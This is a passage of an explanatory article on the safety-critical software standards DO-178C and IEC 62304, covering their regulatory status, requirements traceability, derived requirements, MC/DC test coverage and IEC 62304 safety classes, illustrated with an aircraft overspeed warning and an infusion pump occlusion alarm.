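# Safety-critical software standards, their agile adaptations, and delegating regulated work to AI agents

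## What the standards are and what they ask for

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, such as the code that moves an aircraft's control surfaces or sets the flow of an infusion pump. Companies mostly follow DO-178C when they write such code for aircraft and IEC 62304 when they write it for medical devices. Under both standards, a developer must do much the same things: write down what the software must do, keep records that connect those statements to the code and the tests, and let an assessor inspect the records. The publishers charge for both texts, so much of what outsiders know about individual clauses comes from regulators, free previews and papers by engineers who have a copy.

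### Who publishes them, and how they bind

RTCA, an American body that writes technical standards for aviation, published DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, in December 2011. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, published the equivalent text as ED-12C in January 2012. The guidance consists of objectives, activities that would satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence. The number of objectives depends on the software level, which runs from A (failure may be catastrophic) to E (no safety effect).

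RTCA and EUROCAE don't make law, so DO-178C gets its force from the aviation regulators. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), a notice from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that airborne software meets the airworthiness rules. A company that proposes another method must show an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA's approval for the particular product. The American notice, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), "does not constitute a regulation", but a company that chooses this means of compliance "must follow it in all applicable respects". The FAA still lists the notice as active.

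A company can choose whether to follow DO-178C, but if it does, both agencies expect it to satisfy every objective for its software level, submit certain documents, and provide the rest on request. The alternative is to argue equivalence from scratch for each product, so most companies have a strong reason to treat DO-178C as if it were compulsory.

IEC 62304, *Medical device software – Software life cycle processes*, is an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard prepared with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). All 23 ISO members that voted on the first edition, published in 2006, approved it. A 2015 amendment added rules for older software and made risk part of how manufacturers classify their software. The standard applies to software that is itself a medical device and to software inside one. It covers maintenance as well as development because many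 incidents in the field trace back to servicing and badly handled updates.

Under the consolidated text, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), a manufacturer complies by carrying out every process, activity and task that applies to the software's safety class (A, B or C, based on the harm the software could contribute to). An auditor from inside or outside the company inspects the documentation and assesses the work. Where a clause says "as appropriate", the manufacturer may skip the task only with a documented justification. IEC itself does not certify anyone. The standard also assumes that the manufacturer already has a quality management system and follows ISO 14971 for risk management.

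Medical regulators recognise IEC 62304 in different ways. The 2015 *Statement regarding Use of IEC 62304:2006* from IMDRF, a forum of national device regulators, records their positions that year. Australia took compliance as evidence that a device met the country's essential principles. Canada listed it as a recognised standard and expected evidence "equivalent or better". China had translated it into a recommended national standard. Japan did not refer to it but let companies use it in their explanations to the regulator. In the United States, a company could submit a declaration of conformity to help meet a requirement for approval.

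The American position has changed little since. In *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), the FDA, the US device regulator, encourages companies to consider consensus standards, including IEC 62304, but this guidance binds neither the companies nor the FDA. The FDA's quality regulation is binding, and since 2 February 2026 it has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality management systems.

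The standard's legal status is less settled in Europe. A device that conforms to a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements once the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The European version, EN 62304, had that status in 2015, but a new regulation has since replaced the directives of that time, and the presumption now depends on a new list. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026) added fourteen entries to that list in June 2026, none of them EN 62304. The list now holds 65 references, according to *New harmonised standards for Medical Devices and In Vitro Diagnostics Regulations* (2026), a notice from the trade association MedTech Europe. A manufacturer who wants the presumption has to check the current list and cannot rely on the 2015 status.

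IEC is also preparing a second edition. The British standards body's project page, BSI's *BS EN IEC 62304 BS EN 62304 Ed2. Medical device software*, gives the new scope as health software, a wider category that includes medical device software. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), a draft would replace the three safety classes with two levels. Accounts of progress conflict. *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, from the engineering company Critical Software, dates the start of the final-draft stage to 22 May 2026. The Serbian standards body's record of the IEC project ends at a much earlier stage, the approval of a working draft for registration as a committee draft, dated 25 April 2025. The 2006 edition, as amended in 2015, remains the one to work from until IEC publishes its successor.

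### The vocabulary, with a microwave oven

A requirement is a written, checkable statement of what the software must or must not do, such as "When the door opens, heating stops within one second" for a microwave oven. A tester opens the door mid-cycle, times the cut-off, and files the result as test 14. A trace link is an entry in the project's records that connects the requirement to test 14 or to the lines of code that cut the power.

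Once the team has approved and frozen its list of requirements, the list is a baseline. Anyone who then wants to change a requirement, for example from one second to half a second, has to go through a recorded change procedure, and can follow the trace links to find the code and the test it affects.

Verification means checking that the work meets its requirements. If heating stopped after 0.7 seconds in test 14, the oven passed, because the limit was one second. Validation means checking that the requirements and the product serve the intended use. For the oven, this includes checking whether one second is short enough for a person who reaches in quickly, and whether households with toddlers need a door lock that the requirements omit. An oven can pass every verification test and still fail validation. IEC 62304 covers verification of the software but leaves validation and final release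 of the device to other standards, even when the device is entirely software.

Engineers want bidirectional traceability, which means trace links that they can follow from requirement to code and test and back. According to *SWE-052*, a page of NASA's software handbook, following the links forward exposes requirements that have no code or no test, and following them backward exposes code that no requirement called for, which NASA calls an "orphan". The team then has to decide whether the orphan is necessary and, if it is, add the missing requirement.

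### Written, traceable, and before the code

Writing requirements down, making them traceable, and writing them before the code are three separate demands, though people discussing these standards often treat them as one. A team can write requirements without linking them to anything, or write the code in March and a fully linked set of requirements in June.

The standards explicitly require documentation. *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023), a clause-level reading of DO-178C, reports that the team must produce requirements data and a design description. IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to document its tasks but does not prescribe the documents' names or format. A requirement in a database record or a work-tracking tool is as acceptable as one in a bound specification, provided that an auditor can inspect it.

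The standards also explicitly require traceability. Ribeiro and colleagues report that DO-178C trace data must show two-way links from aircraft system requirements to high-level requirements (what the software must do), then to low-level requirements (detailed enough to write code from directly), and then to source code. A parallel chain links requirements to test cases, test cases to test procedures, and procedures to results. Commentators on IEC 62304 report a comparable clause requiring the development plan to provide for traceability between system requirements, software requirements, software tests and the safety measures that the software implements.

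The demand that requirements come first is less strict than people often assume. In DO-178C, developers derive low-level requirements from high-level ones and write code from the low-level ones, so each piece of code starts from a requirement. For the oven, the team must settle the one-second rule before anyone programs the door, but it doesn't have to finish the requirements for the clock and the defrost setting first. Ribeiro and colleagues find no clause that imposes the waterfall life cycle, in which a team completes each phase (requirements, design, code, test) for the whole product before starting the next. IEC states that IEC 62304 "does not prescribe a specific life cycle model" and that the manufacturer chooses one and maps the required tasks onto it.

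Teams can also add requirements that turn up late. DO-178C calls a requirement "derived" if it arises from a decision made during development and does not trace directly to a higher-level requirement. NASA says that when design or coding on its projects leads to a new requirement, the team confirms that it falls within the project's scope, adds it to the requirements document, and revises the trace matrix to include the matching design, code and tests.

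Order within a single piece of work does matter, though. Suppose a programmer writes door code with a two-second delay, reads it back, and then writes the requirement "heating stops within two seconds". The requirement is in writing, the links are complete, and the test passes. But because the requirement was taken from the code, the test shows only that the code does what the programmer read in it, not that a two-second delay is acceptable.

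DO-178C does require planning for the whole project to come first. Ribeiro and colleagues list five plans that a company defines before it specifies any requirements. They cover certification, development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management (the control of versions and changes). The company also sets its own rules for writing requirements, designs and code. The plans settle how the team will work and what evidence it will produce. They can describe a waterfall or a series of short cycles, and the team must then follow them.

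### Why firms built in phases anyway

Neither standard calls for a waterfall, but the method has a hold on both industries, partly for historical reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues list the waterfall method among the themes of DO-178A, the 1985 version, and date the turn to objectives and a freer choice of method to DO-178B in 1992. By then a generation of engineers had learned to work in phases. The V-model, a variant of the waterfall that adds verification and validation phases, dates from the late 1980s and remains influential. Diagrams may also have reinforced the waterfall's hold. IEC 62304 contains one of software as part of the V-model, and its overview figure shows the activities from planning to release in an order that a reader could easily mistake for a schedule.

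Some aerospace companies also save money by reusing mature, approved waterfall plans that need only minor changes for each new project. EASA lets a company with established DO-178B processes keep using them for new software if it meets several conditions, including making no significant changes to those processes or to its development environment. A company that switches to short development cycles may lose this permission.

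Audits also encourage teams to work in phases. Certification authorities commonly audit a project at four points: after the company has reviewed and baselined its plans, after it has written and reviewed at least half of the code, after it has done the same for about half of the tests, and at the end. A team could reach each point by finishing slices of the product, but phases are easier to schedule. Changes after a baseline also take more work, because they need a formal procedure and a fresh round of checks, so managers will naturally try to get everything right at the beginning.

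Ribeiro and colleagues say the prevailing opinion in the aerospace industry is that the waterfall is mandatory, and they reject it. They argue from the text of the standard and have no project to show how an auditor would respond. They also concede that DO-178C's emphasis on planning and documentation makes short cycles hard to adopt without significant tailoring. It seems that the waterfall is a habit with good economic reasons behind it, and that a company can drop it only if it is willing to rewrite its plans.

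### Short cycles, AI agents and the question of how much to fix

The usual alternative is agile development. A team works in iterations, usually of one to four weeks, and each iteration ends with an increment, a working result that somebody can try out. The team often records what users want as user stories, such as "As a parent, I want to lock the oven door so that my toddler cannot open it." It keeps stories and other pending work in an ordered list, the backlog, and draws from it for each iteration. The definition of done is a fixed list of conditions that a piece of work must meet to count as finished. For the oven door, it might include a reviewed requirement, code linked to that requirement, and a passed test. These practices don't rule out written requirements or trace links, and AAMI TIR45, a guidance document for medical device makers, shows how to fit the tasks of IEC 62304 into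 iterations.

Either a person or an AI agent can now pick up a story. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan and carry out multi-step work with tools such as a code editor and a test runner.

Before handing work to a colleague, a contractor or an agent, a team has to decide how much to specify in advance and how much to leave to be found out during the work. The standards give only part of the answer. If the oven's makers specify too little, whoever programs the door may never learn of the one-second limit, and the tester has nothing to test against. If they specify too much, their guesses about toddlers and door locks become part of the baseline, and they have to make a formal change each time a guess turns out to be wrong.

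## How DO-178C ties requirements to code and tests

Under DO-178C, a team works down a chain of requirements, each more detailed than the one above it, and follows a set procedure when it discovers something the chain left out. For example, suppose an aircraft needs an overspeed warning, a tone that must sound within 500 milliseconds (ms) of the aircraft exceeding its speed limit. To check that the tone works, the crew can also switch on a test mode before take-off, which sounds it whatever the speed.

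### From the aircraft to the code

The chain starts with systems engineers, who decide what the aircraft must do and allocate part of the work to software, in this case reading the speed sensor and commanding the tone. DO-178B left much of what the systems and software teams had to tell each other implicit, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a non-policy guide for the agency's own engineers. DO-178C lists the information that each team must send to the other.

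The software team then writes high-level requirements. In the interview *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (Wong, 2014), Romanski, who headed a verification company and had served on the DO-178C committee, describes them as the intended behaviour of the software at its boundary with the rest of the system. The 500 ms rule and the rule that test mode always sounds the tone are both examples, and neither depends on how the programmers organise the code.

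Next, the designer chooses an architecture and writes the low-level requirements. For the warning, these might require the software to read the speed every 50 ms, set a flag when the speed is too high, and command the tone when the flag is set.

The links between the two levels are often many-to-many. Romanski says that several low-level requirements may implement one high-level requirement, and that one low-level requirement may serve several high-level ones. For example, a requirement to read the speed every 50 ms could serve both the cockpit's speed display and the warning. Auditors kept asking Verocel to explain such links, so the company now attaches a written commentary to any link whose reason isn't obvious. Each link and commentary has its own identifier, version and review status.

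The commentary matters because a link alone shows only that somebody thought two items were related. None of the low-level requirements for the warning mentions 500 ms, so a reviewer has to add up the delays to tell whether they satisfy the rule, and that sum needs to be written down where the reviewer can see it.

The programmers then write the code, and the testers link their tests to the requirements. DO-178C gave these verification links their own section and made trace data a separate item that the company must produce. The FAA expected this to change little for its engineers, who had always checked the links in both directions. In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, a paper on what AI governance could borrow from aviation, Zietsman (2026) notes that code without a requirement counts as a finding against the company even if it works correctly.

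Some teams have tried to shorten the chain by merging the two levels of requirements or by using pseudocode (a program sketched in near-English) as the low-level requirements. EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013) shows that the agency's guidance once had a section on each practice, but the agency dropped both sections because DO-248C, a companion volume to the standard, had clarified the practices. Using pseudocode this way can hide errors. If the designer reverses a comparison in the pseudocode and the programmer copies it, the code matches its low-level requirement, and only a test against the high-level requirement would expose the mistake.

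### Objectives, levels and independence

The system safety process sets the software level according to how severe the consequences would be if the function failed. The level determines how many objectives apply. *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, a paper by Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, counts 43 of the 71 objectives at level A as verification.

Some objectives also require independence, which Ansys, another tool vendor, describes as having someone other than the author of an item check it. At level A, the programmer who wrote the overspeed comparison cannot also confirm that it meets its low-level requirement. At lower levels, the author may do more of the checking.

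| Level | Effect of failure | Objectives | Needing independence, per Rapita Systems | Most that DO-178B's counts allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | not known |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | not known |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cross-check supports the total of 71 objectives for level A. DO-178C's predecessor, DO-178B, had 66 at that level, according to the online study notes *Civil Aircrafts ==> Avionics ==> Software ==> DO-178B/DO-178C (guidelines)*, and the FAA's guide shows five additions. Two concern parameter data files, which hold settings that a team loads alongside the program. One concerns machine code that the compiler adds, and two come from changes to the quality assurance objectives.

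Rapita's counts of objectives that require independence fail the same check. The study notes give 25 at level A under DO-178B. Even if all five additions required independence, the total would be 30, and the FAA's guide mentions no older objective for which DO-178C added that requirement. The same arithmetic gives at most 18 at level B. Study notes are weak evidence, but Rapita's figures exceed both limits by three, which looks like a difference in counting. It would be safer to treat 30 and 18 as upper limits and to read the official tables before relying on any of these numbers.

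The drop from 62 objectives at level C to 26 at level D reflects a change in what the authorities examine. DO-178C removed the level D objectives for developing low-level requirements and source code, so the company still writes code but no longer has to present it or the low-level requirements as evidence. EASA likewise leaves the design description and source code out of the approved design data for level D. The remaining evidence mainly shows whether the software does what its high-level requirements describe.

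### Plans and the conditions for moving on

A company writes five plans at the start. In one of them, the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, it proposes to the authority how it will satisfy the objectives and oversee any suppliers.

The FAA's guide tells engineers to compare the plans with the activities that DO-178C describes for each objective. If the company proposes a different activity, the engineers should look for a document asking the FAA to approve it. A company with unusual working methods has to make its case at this stage, when a rejection wastes much less work than it would after two years of development.

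At the end, the company submits a Software Accomplishment Summary, which the FAA's guide treats as a completed version of the certification plan. It also lists the known problems that remain. For each one, the company must describe any limits on the function and any possible effect on safety, and justify leaving the problem open. An aircraft can therefore enter service with known software defects if the authority has seen them and accepted the reasons.

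The plans also contain transition criteria, the conditions that a team must meet before it starts the next process or returns to an earlier one. Typical criteria for starting to code are that the requirements have been reviewed, are under version control, and have complete trace links. The company writes its own criteria, and its quality assurance staff check that the team meets them.

The criteria apply only to the inputs that a process needs, which is why the oven's makers could program the door before settling the clock. When the later inputs arrive, the team must check whether its earlier outputs are still valid. Suppose the team programs the overspeed warning first, and the stall warning then turns out to need the same loudspeaker. Somebody has to decide which tone takes priority, and the team must revisit overspeed requirements, code and tests it had considered finished.

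A programmer who finds that a requirement is impossible, or a tester who finds that it's ambiguous, sends it back to be corrected, and the team meets the transition criteria again before going on. Early starts therefore risk rework, and managers have to weigh that risk against the time they save. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, writes that requirements often change during aerospace projects despite exhaustive analysis beforehand. If so, most teams will do some of this rework however they schedule the project.

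### Derived requirements

Teams sometimes discover during development that the software needs new behaviour. The designer of the overspeed warning finds that the speed signal is noisy. One bad reading could set off the tone, and crews who hear false alarms may start to ignore it. So the designer adds a filter that makes the software declare an overspeed only after three consecutive readings above the limit, taken 50 ms apart.

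If the speed passes the limit just after a reading, the third high reading arrives up to 150 ms later. Without the filter, the software would detect the excess speed within 50 ms. The high-level requirements don't cover a filter or this delay, so the filter is a derived requirement.

The filter changes what the software does, because an overspeed that lasts 90 ms no longer triggers any warning. According to the FAA, DO-178C made the definition of a derived requirement more precise by covering functionality that goes beyond the higher-level requirements. On that reading the filter is derived, even though a designer could plausibly argue that it traces to the 500 ms rule because it is part of how the software detects an overspeed.

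DO-178C requires the team to record each derived requirement, whether high-level or low-level, with the reason for it, and to send it to the people responsible for the system, including those who carry out the system safety assessment. DO-178B's stated objective was to send derived requirements to the safety assessment, and DO-178C added the wider system process. In its guide, the FAA tells engineers to look for evidence that the company sent the derived requirements and that the people responsible for the system explicitly responded.

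The systems engineers need to see the filter because they know about delays outside the software that the software team doesn't. Suppose the speed sensor takes 200 ms to report a change and the audio unit takes another 200 ms to produce a tone. The filter then raises the worst-case delay from 450 ms to 550 ms, so the aircraft breaks the 500 ms rule even though every piece of software meets its own low-level requirement.

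| | Sensor | Detection in software | Audio unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 ms | up to 50 ms | 200 ms | up to 450 ms |
| Three readings, 50 ms apart | 200 ms | up to 150 ms | 200 ms | up to 550 ms |
| Three readings, 25 ms apart | 200 ms | up to 75 ms | 200 ms | up to 475 ms |

The safety engineers might raise a different objection, that in gusty air the speed could hover around the limit and give readings of high, high, low, high, high, low. The count would restart at every low reading, so the tone would never sound even though two in three readings were above the limit. The engineers may decide that this is harmless, or they may ask for a filter that counts two high readings out of any three. The designer, who was thinking about noise, could easily have missed this case.

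Recording the reason helps engineers make later changes. If the manufacturer fits a better sensor in five years, an engineer who knows that the filter was there to suppress noise can consider removing it. Without the reason, the engineer would see only "three consecutive readings", have to guess why the filter was there, and probably leave it alone.

Once the filter is part of a baseline, changing it requires another round of assessment and verification. DO-178C requires the team to assess how any software change affects the system requirements, tell the systems engineers, and deal with their reply. If EASA has already approved the software, it asks for a change impact analysis, which establishes how far the changes extend and what the company must verify again. To change the filter from three readings to two, an engineer will need the commentary that adds up the delays as well as the linked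 code and tests.

This procedure is the standard's main way of handling discoveries made during development, and it seems a good one. The team can find things out late, so long as it treats each finding as a requirement and lets people outside the software team judge it. The procedure's weak point is that the designer has to notice that the filter is a new requirement. A programmer who quietly adds the filter to the code may not think of it as one. The label also brings extra paperwork and scrutiny, which gives a designer in a hurry a reason not to use it.

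### Testing against the requirements

Tests give a second chance to notice when code doesn't meet its requirements. Under DO-178C, a tester works out the expected result from the requirements and then checks whether the code produces it. In his interview with Wong, Romanski warns against tools that generate tests from the structure of the code, because they risk "testing what the code does rather than checking what it's supposed to do". He calls the practice a violation of DO-178C. His company sells a competing approach, but his argument still holds, for the same reason that the oven's two-second delay passed its test.

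The standard divides requirements-based tests into normal-range tests and robustness tests. Normal-range tests for the warning would include three high readings in a row, which should sound the tone, and two high readings followed by a low one, which should not. Robustness tests cover abnormal conditions, such as a sensor that fails or reports an impossible speed.

DO-178C treats robustness tests as requirements-based too. According to a note reported in the FAA's guide, the team cannot fully meet the criteria for these tests if the requirements don't specify the correct response to abnormal conditions. If a test case exposes such a gap, the team should modify the requirements.

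For the filter, a tester might try to write a case in which the sensor reports two high readings, drops out for one reading, and then reports another high one. "Three consecutive readings" doesn't specify whether the lost reading breaks the sequence, so the tester can't tell whether the tone should sound and has no expected result to write down. The team has found a missing requirement without running any code. The question goes back to the designer and, since the answer affects when the warning sounds, on to the systems engineers.

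### What uncovered code reveals

After the tests pass, the team measures structural coverage, or how much of the code the tests exercised. At Verocel, engineers rerun the requirements-based tests with a tool that records which code executes. The purpose is to find code that no test reached, which needs an explanation because every requirement has tests.

The simplest explanation is a missing test. If no test covers test mode, for example, the team adds one. A requirement may also be missing. The programmer may have added a line that discards any reading above 1,000 knots, which is sensible, but no requirement calls for it. The team must then write the requirement, probably as a derived one, and send it through the procedure that the programmer skipped.

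Unexecuted code may also be extraneous, which is DO-178C's term for code that traces to no requirement. Extraneous code includes dead code, which the FAA's guide attributes to design errors. By contrast, the team keeps deactivated code on purpose, perhaps for an option that another airline has bought, and has to make sure that it cannot interfere with the rest of the software. According to the guide, some developers under DO-178B assured only the mechanism that switches such code off. DO-178C requires them to develop the deactivated code itself to the standard. FAA engineers check that the company has put each piece of unexecuted code in the right category, because it could otherwise label code that nobody can explain as deactivated.

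Companies differ on which tests should count toward code coverage. Verocel counts only tests of low-level requirements. Romanski criticises companies that also count high-level tests, because half of the code may run while the system is starting up, without any test checking what it does. Counting only low-level tests makes it more likely that a test has checked the result of each line it ran, but it costs more, and Romanski acknowledges that other companies routinely count both.

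The team may measure coverage in the source code or in the compiled machine code. At level A, it must also verify any machine code the compiler adds that doesn't correspond directly to the source.

Coverage analysis also examines the connections between components. Data coupling means that one component depends on data another supplies, and control coupling means that one component influences whether or when another runs. In the overspeed software, the filter might set a flag that a separate component reads before it commands the tone. Each could pass its own tests even if one uses 1 to mean "too fast" and the other uses it to mean "normal". In 2013, EASA judged that DO-178C gave too little guidance on this analysis and proposed its own. Verocel tests every function as part of the complete linked program that will fly, so that the tests exercise the real connections.

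Structural coverage can't reveal missing code. If the requirements don't mention a lost reading and the programmer didn't think of it either, there is no code for that case to show up as unexecuted, and coverage can still reach 100 per cent. Some accidents have involved software that did exactly what its requirements specified.

### MC/DC and four tests for the overspeed warning

The required test coverage increases with the level. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A condition is a single true-or-false test, such as "sensor valid", and a decision is the expression that combines conditions into one result. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) defines the criterion as showing,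 by execution, that each condition "independently and correctly" affects its decision's outcome.

Suppose that the overspeed software is at level A and that it sounds the tone according to this decision:

(speed above limit AND sensor valid) OR test mode

Three conditions give eight possible combinations. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Speed above limit | Sensor valid | Test mode | Tone |
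|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | sounds |
| 2 | no | yes | no | silent |
| 3 | yes | no | no | silent |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the speed, and the outcome changes, so the speed affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the sensor, and tests 3 and 4 for test mode.

MC/DC requires more than level B's rule because tests can make a decision come out both true and false without revealing an error. If the programmer typed OR in place of AND, the tone would sound whenever the sensor was valid. A team could run one test with a high speed and a valid sensor and another with both conditions false. The decision would come out true in the first and false in the second, and the tone would sound and stay silent as it should. To reach MC/DC, the team would also have to run a test with only a high speed or only a valid sensor, and the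 tone would sound when the requirement calls for silence.

A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ, as the tool vendor LDRA explains. With six conditions, that is 7 tests instead of 64. Running the minimum number of tests doesn't guarantee coverage, though. A worked example in Verifysoft's *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage (MC/DC)* has the decision "(a or b) and (c or d)" and five tests, the minimum for four conditions. In all five, a is false, and c is true only when a and b are both false, so c never affects the result and the tests demonstrate the effect of only b and d.

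Many developers in an industry survey thought MC/DC was difficult to meet and exorbitantly expensive, according to *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst of NASA and Veerhusen of the avionics company Rockwell Collins. The paper attributes some of the difficulty to how little had been published about MC/DC.

Even complete MC/DC can miss a plain mistake. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place:

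speed above limit AND (sensor valid OR test mode)

All four tests in the table still pass, and they achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code, since each condition still changes the outcome by itself. But when the crew switches on test mode before take-off, the tone does not sound because the speed is below the limit. Test 4 does not reveal this because it happens to combine test mode with a high speed.

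Test mode is required to sound the tone at any speed, so a tester working from that requirement would naturally try it on a parked aircraft and find the fault at once. That case, with a low speed, an invalid sensor and test mode on, could also replace test 4. It differs from test 2 in both the sensor and test mode, but the sensor cannot affect the result while the speed is low. The FAA accepts this variant, called masking MC/DC, under DO-178C.

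The FAA's guide also separates choosing tests from measuring coverage. A note in DO-178B suggested that developers could use MC/DC to choose a complete set of logic tests, but DO-178C deleted it. Developers now have to decide how many logic tests the requirements need and justify that number. If they don't justify it, FAA engineers should establish that the tests cover every combination of conditions, which is eight for the overspeed warning.

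## How IEC 62304 scales its demands to the risk of harm

Under DO-178C, the software level depends on how severe the consequences of a failure would be. IEC 62304 classifies software similarly, but a manufacturer may also count protection outside the software, such as a mechanical stop. Software in a well-protected device can therefore fall into a lower class, which requires less documentation.

An infusion pump, for example, pushes a drug through a line into a patient's vein. If the line kinks or somebody leaves a clamp closed, the drug stops reaching the patient, but the pump keeps pushing and the line stretches. When somebody clears the blockage, the stored drug enters the vein all at once. Pumps therefore have an occlusion (blocked line) alarm. In this example, the alarm is software that reads a pressure sensor and, when the pressure passes a limit, stops the motor and sounds a tone.

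### How a manufacturer assigns a class

Since the 2015 amendment, the manufacturer has worked through up to three questions:

- Can the software contribute to a hazardous situation, meaning circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a hazard? If not, it is class A.
- Does the risk remain unacceptable after the manufacturer counts the controls outside the software? If not, it is also class A.
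- How bad could the injury be? The software is class C if somebody could die or suffer a serious injury, and class B if the injury would be less serious.

According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, software that nobody has classified counts as class C.

When choosing the software's safety class, the manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail. Engineers can measure how often a valve wears out, but a programming error is present in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the inputs that trigger it occur, so it is hard to estimate a credible probability for it. According to the Johner Institute, manufacturers tend to overlook that this assumption applies only to choosing the class.

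The question about unacceptable risk is also awkwardly worded. Regulators generally keep devices with unacceptable risks off the market, so a literal reading would put all software on sale in class A. The question makes sense only if the manufacturer ignores any protection the software itself provides.

A control can lower the class if it is outside the software system, even if it is inside the device. The Johner Institute's examples include a motor that physically cannot exceed a safe speed, a second software system on its own hardware that checks the first, and a user who checks a value before anyone acts on it. A component that monitors another component of the same software system may make the device safer, but it can't lower the class, probably because one fault, such as a crashed processor, could disable both. The manufacturer must check that each control is in place and works, which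 usually means a usability test if the control depends on a person.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, shows why controls outside the software matter. According to Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*, the machine could fire a strong beam without the correct target in place if an operator entered treatment data quickly. Earlier machines in the family had hardware interlocks against this kind of error, while the Therac-25 relied on software. The guide leaves open whether IEC 62304 would have prevented all the machine's problems.

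Manufacturers can also give parts of the software different classes if they show that the parts are sufficiently separate. Running the parts on different hardware is particularly strong evidence of this, and having neither part call the other's code is weaker evidence. The whole system still takes the highest class of any part.

### Classifying the occlusion alarm

Suppose the pump delivers noradrenaline, which keeps up the blood pressure of critically ill patients. If the line blocks and the alarm fails, the patient's blood pressure could collapse before anyone notices the blockage. The software can therefore contribute to a hazardous situation in which the patient could die.

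The manufacturer can't count the alarm as a control because it is part of the software. A nurse might see the patient's blood pressure fall on a separate monitor, but the manufacturer would have to show that this check is reliable without controlling how the hospital sets up its monitors. The alarm is therefore class C. An industry guide, MedDeviceGuide's *IEC 62304 Medical Device Software Lifecycle*, likewise gives software that controls drug dosing as an example of class C.

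A hardware control could change this, but only if it dealt with the whole hazard. A pressure switch that cuts power to the motor would limit the surge of stored drug, but the patient would still be without noradrenaline and nobody would know. If the switch also sounded a buzzer that didn't depend on the software, the manufacturer could argue that the remaining risk was acceptable and that the alarm software was class A.

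That argument would do little to lower the class of the pump's software as a whole, because an error in the code that sets the flow rate could still kill the patient. To keep the alarm code in the lower class, the manufacturer would have to separate it from the flow-rate code. For a few hundred lines, it would probably be easier to accept class C.

### What each class must do

Clauses 5.1 to 5.8 cover development from planning to release:

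- **5.1 Planning.** The team plans its tasks, its deliverables and how it will trace them, and updates the plan as the project goes on.
- **5.2 Requirements.** The team writes down what the software must do, including its alarms.
- **5.3 Architecture.** The team divides the software into parts, called items, and defines how they connect.
- **5.4 Detailed design.** The team designs each unit, which is an item that it doesn't divide any further. The manufacturer decides how small the units are.
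- **5.5 Implementation.** Programmers write the units, and somebody verifies them.
- **5.6 Integration.** The team combines the units and tests that they work together.
- **5.7 System testing.** The team tests the complete software against its requirements.
- **5.8 Release.** The team confirms that verification is complete, lists the known defects and records exactly which version it is releasing.

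The table below shows how the duties grow with the class. It is a second-hand account that follows the Johner Institute's summary and adds details that engineers commonly report from the paid text.

| Clause | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Planning | Yes | Yes | Yes, including standards, methods and tools |
| 5.2 Requirements | Yes | Yes, including risk controls | Same as B |
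| 5.3 Architecture | No | Yes | Yes, including any separation needed for safety |
| 5.4 Detailed design | No | Only the division into units | Yes |
| 5.5 Implementation | Code only | Code and unit verification | Same as B, with extra acceptance criteria |
| 5.6 Integration | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5.7 System testing | Yes, since 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| 5.8 Release | Yes, with fewer checks | Yes | Yes |

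A team can spread these clauses over iterations, but the Johner Institute argues that their layout suggests a fixed sequence. For example, the plan comes first and has to name the tools, although a team can hardly choose tools before it knows the requirements and architecture.

The same article criticises clause 5.2 for mixing requirements with design decisions, such as how to structure a database. It reports that some manufacturers write requirements that satisfy the clause but are useless to developers, and that even some large corporations keep two versions, "one for the auditors and one for the developers". Nobody has counted how common this practice is, but it is worrying because an auditor could approve requirements that the programmers never use.

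The Johner Institute recommends working to class C throughout. It thinks manufacturers gain little from arguing over whether software is class B or C, since professional developers would do detailed design and unit testing anyway. The institute sells help with compliance, so it has an interest in thorough documentation, but American practice supports its argument. The FDA's two documentation levels, Basic and Enhanced, determine how much a company submits, but its guidance on software validation does not set similar levels for what the company must produce. European rules also require a description of the software's design, so a class A manufacturer that skips the architecture may have trouble meeting them.

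### From hazard to test

The hazard analysis in clause 7 produces the traceability links most particular to IEC 62304. Engineers who work with the paid text usually describe a chain from the hazardous situation to the software item involved, the specific cause in the software, the risk control, and the evidence that the control works. Most of this work is required only for classes B and C.

For the pump, the hazardous situation is a patient on noradrenaline with a blocked line and no warning. The software item is the alarm component. One possible cause is that the sensor's driver crashes, so the alarm keeps reading the last normal pressure.

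The team could control this cause by making the software stop the pump and sound the tone if no new reading arrives for one second. That rule becomes a software requirement with its own number. A tester then unplugs the sensor while the pump is running, times the response, and links the result to the requirement and the hazard.

The records cover only the causes the team has thought of. If nobody considers that a driver could crash, the records will contain no control for it, and no broken link will reveal the omission.

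### Third-party software, changes and problem reports

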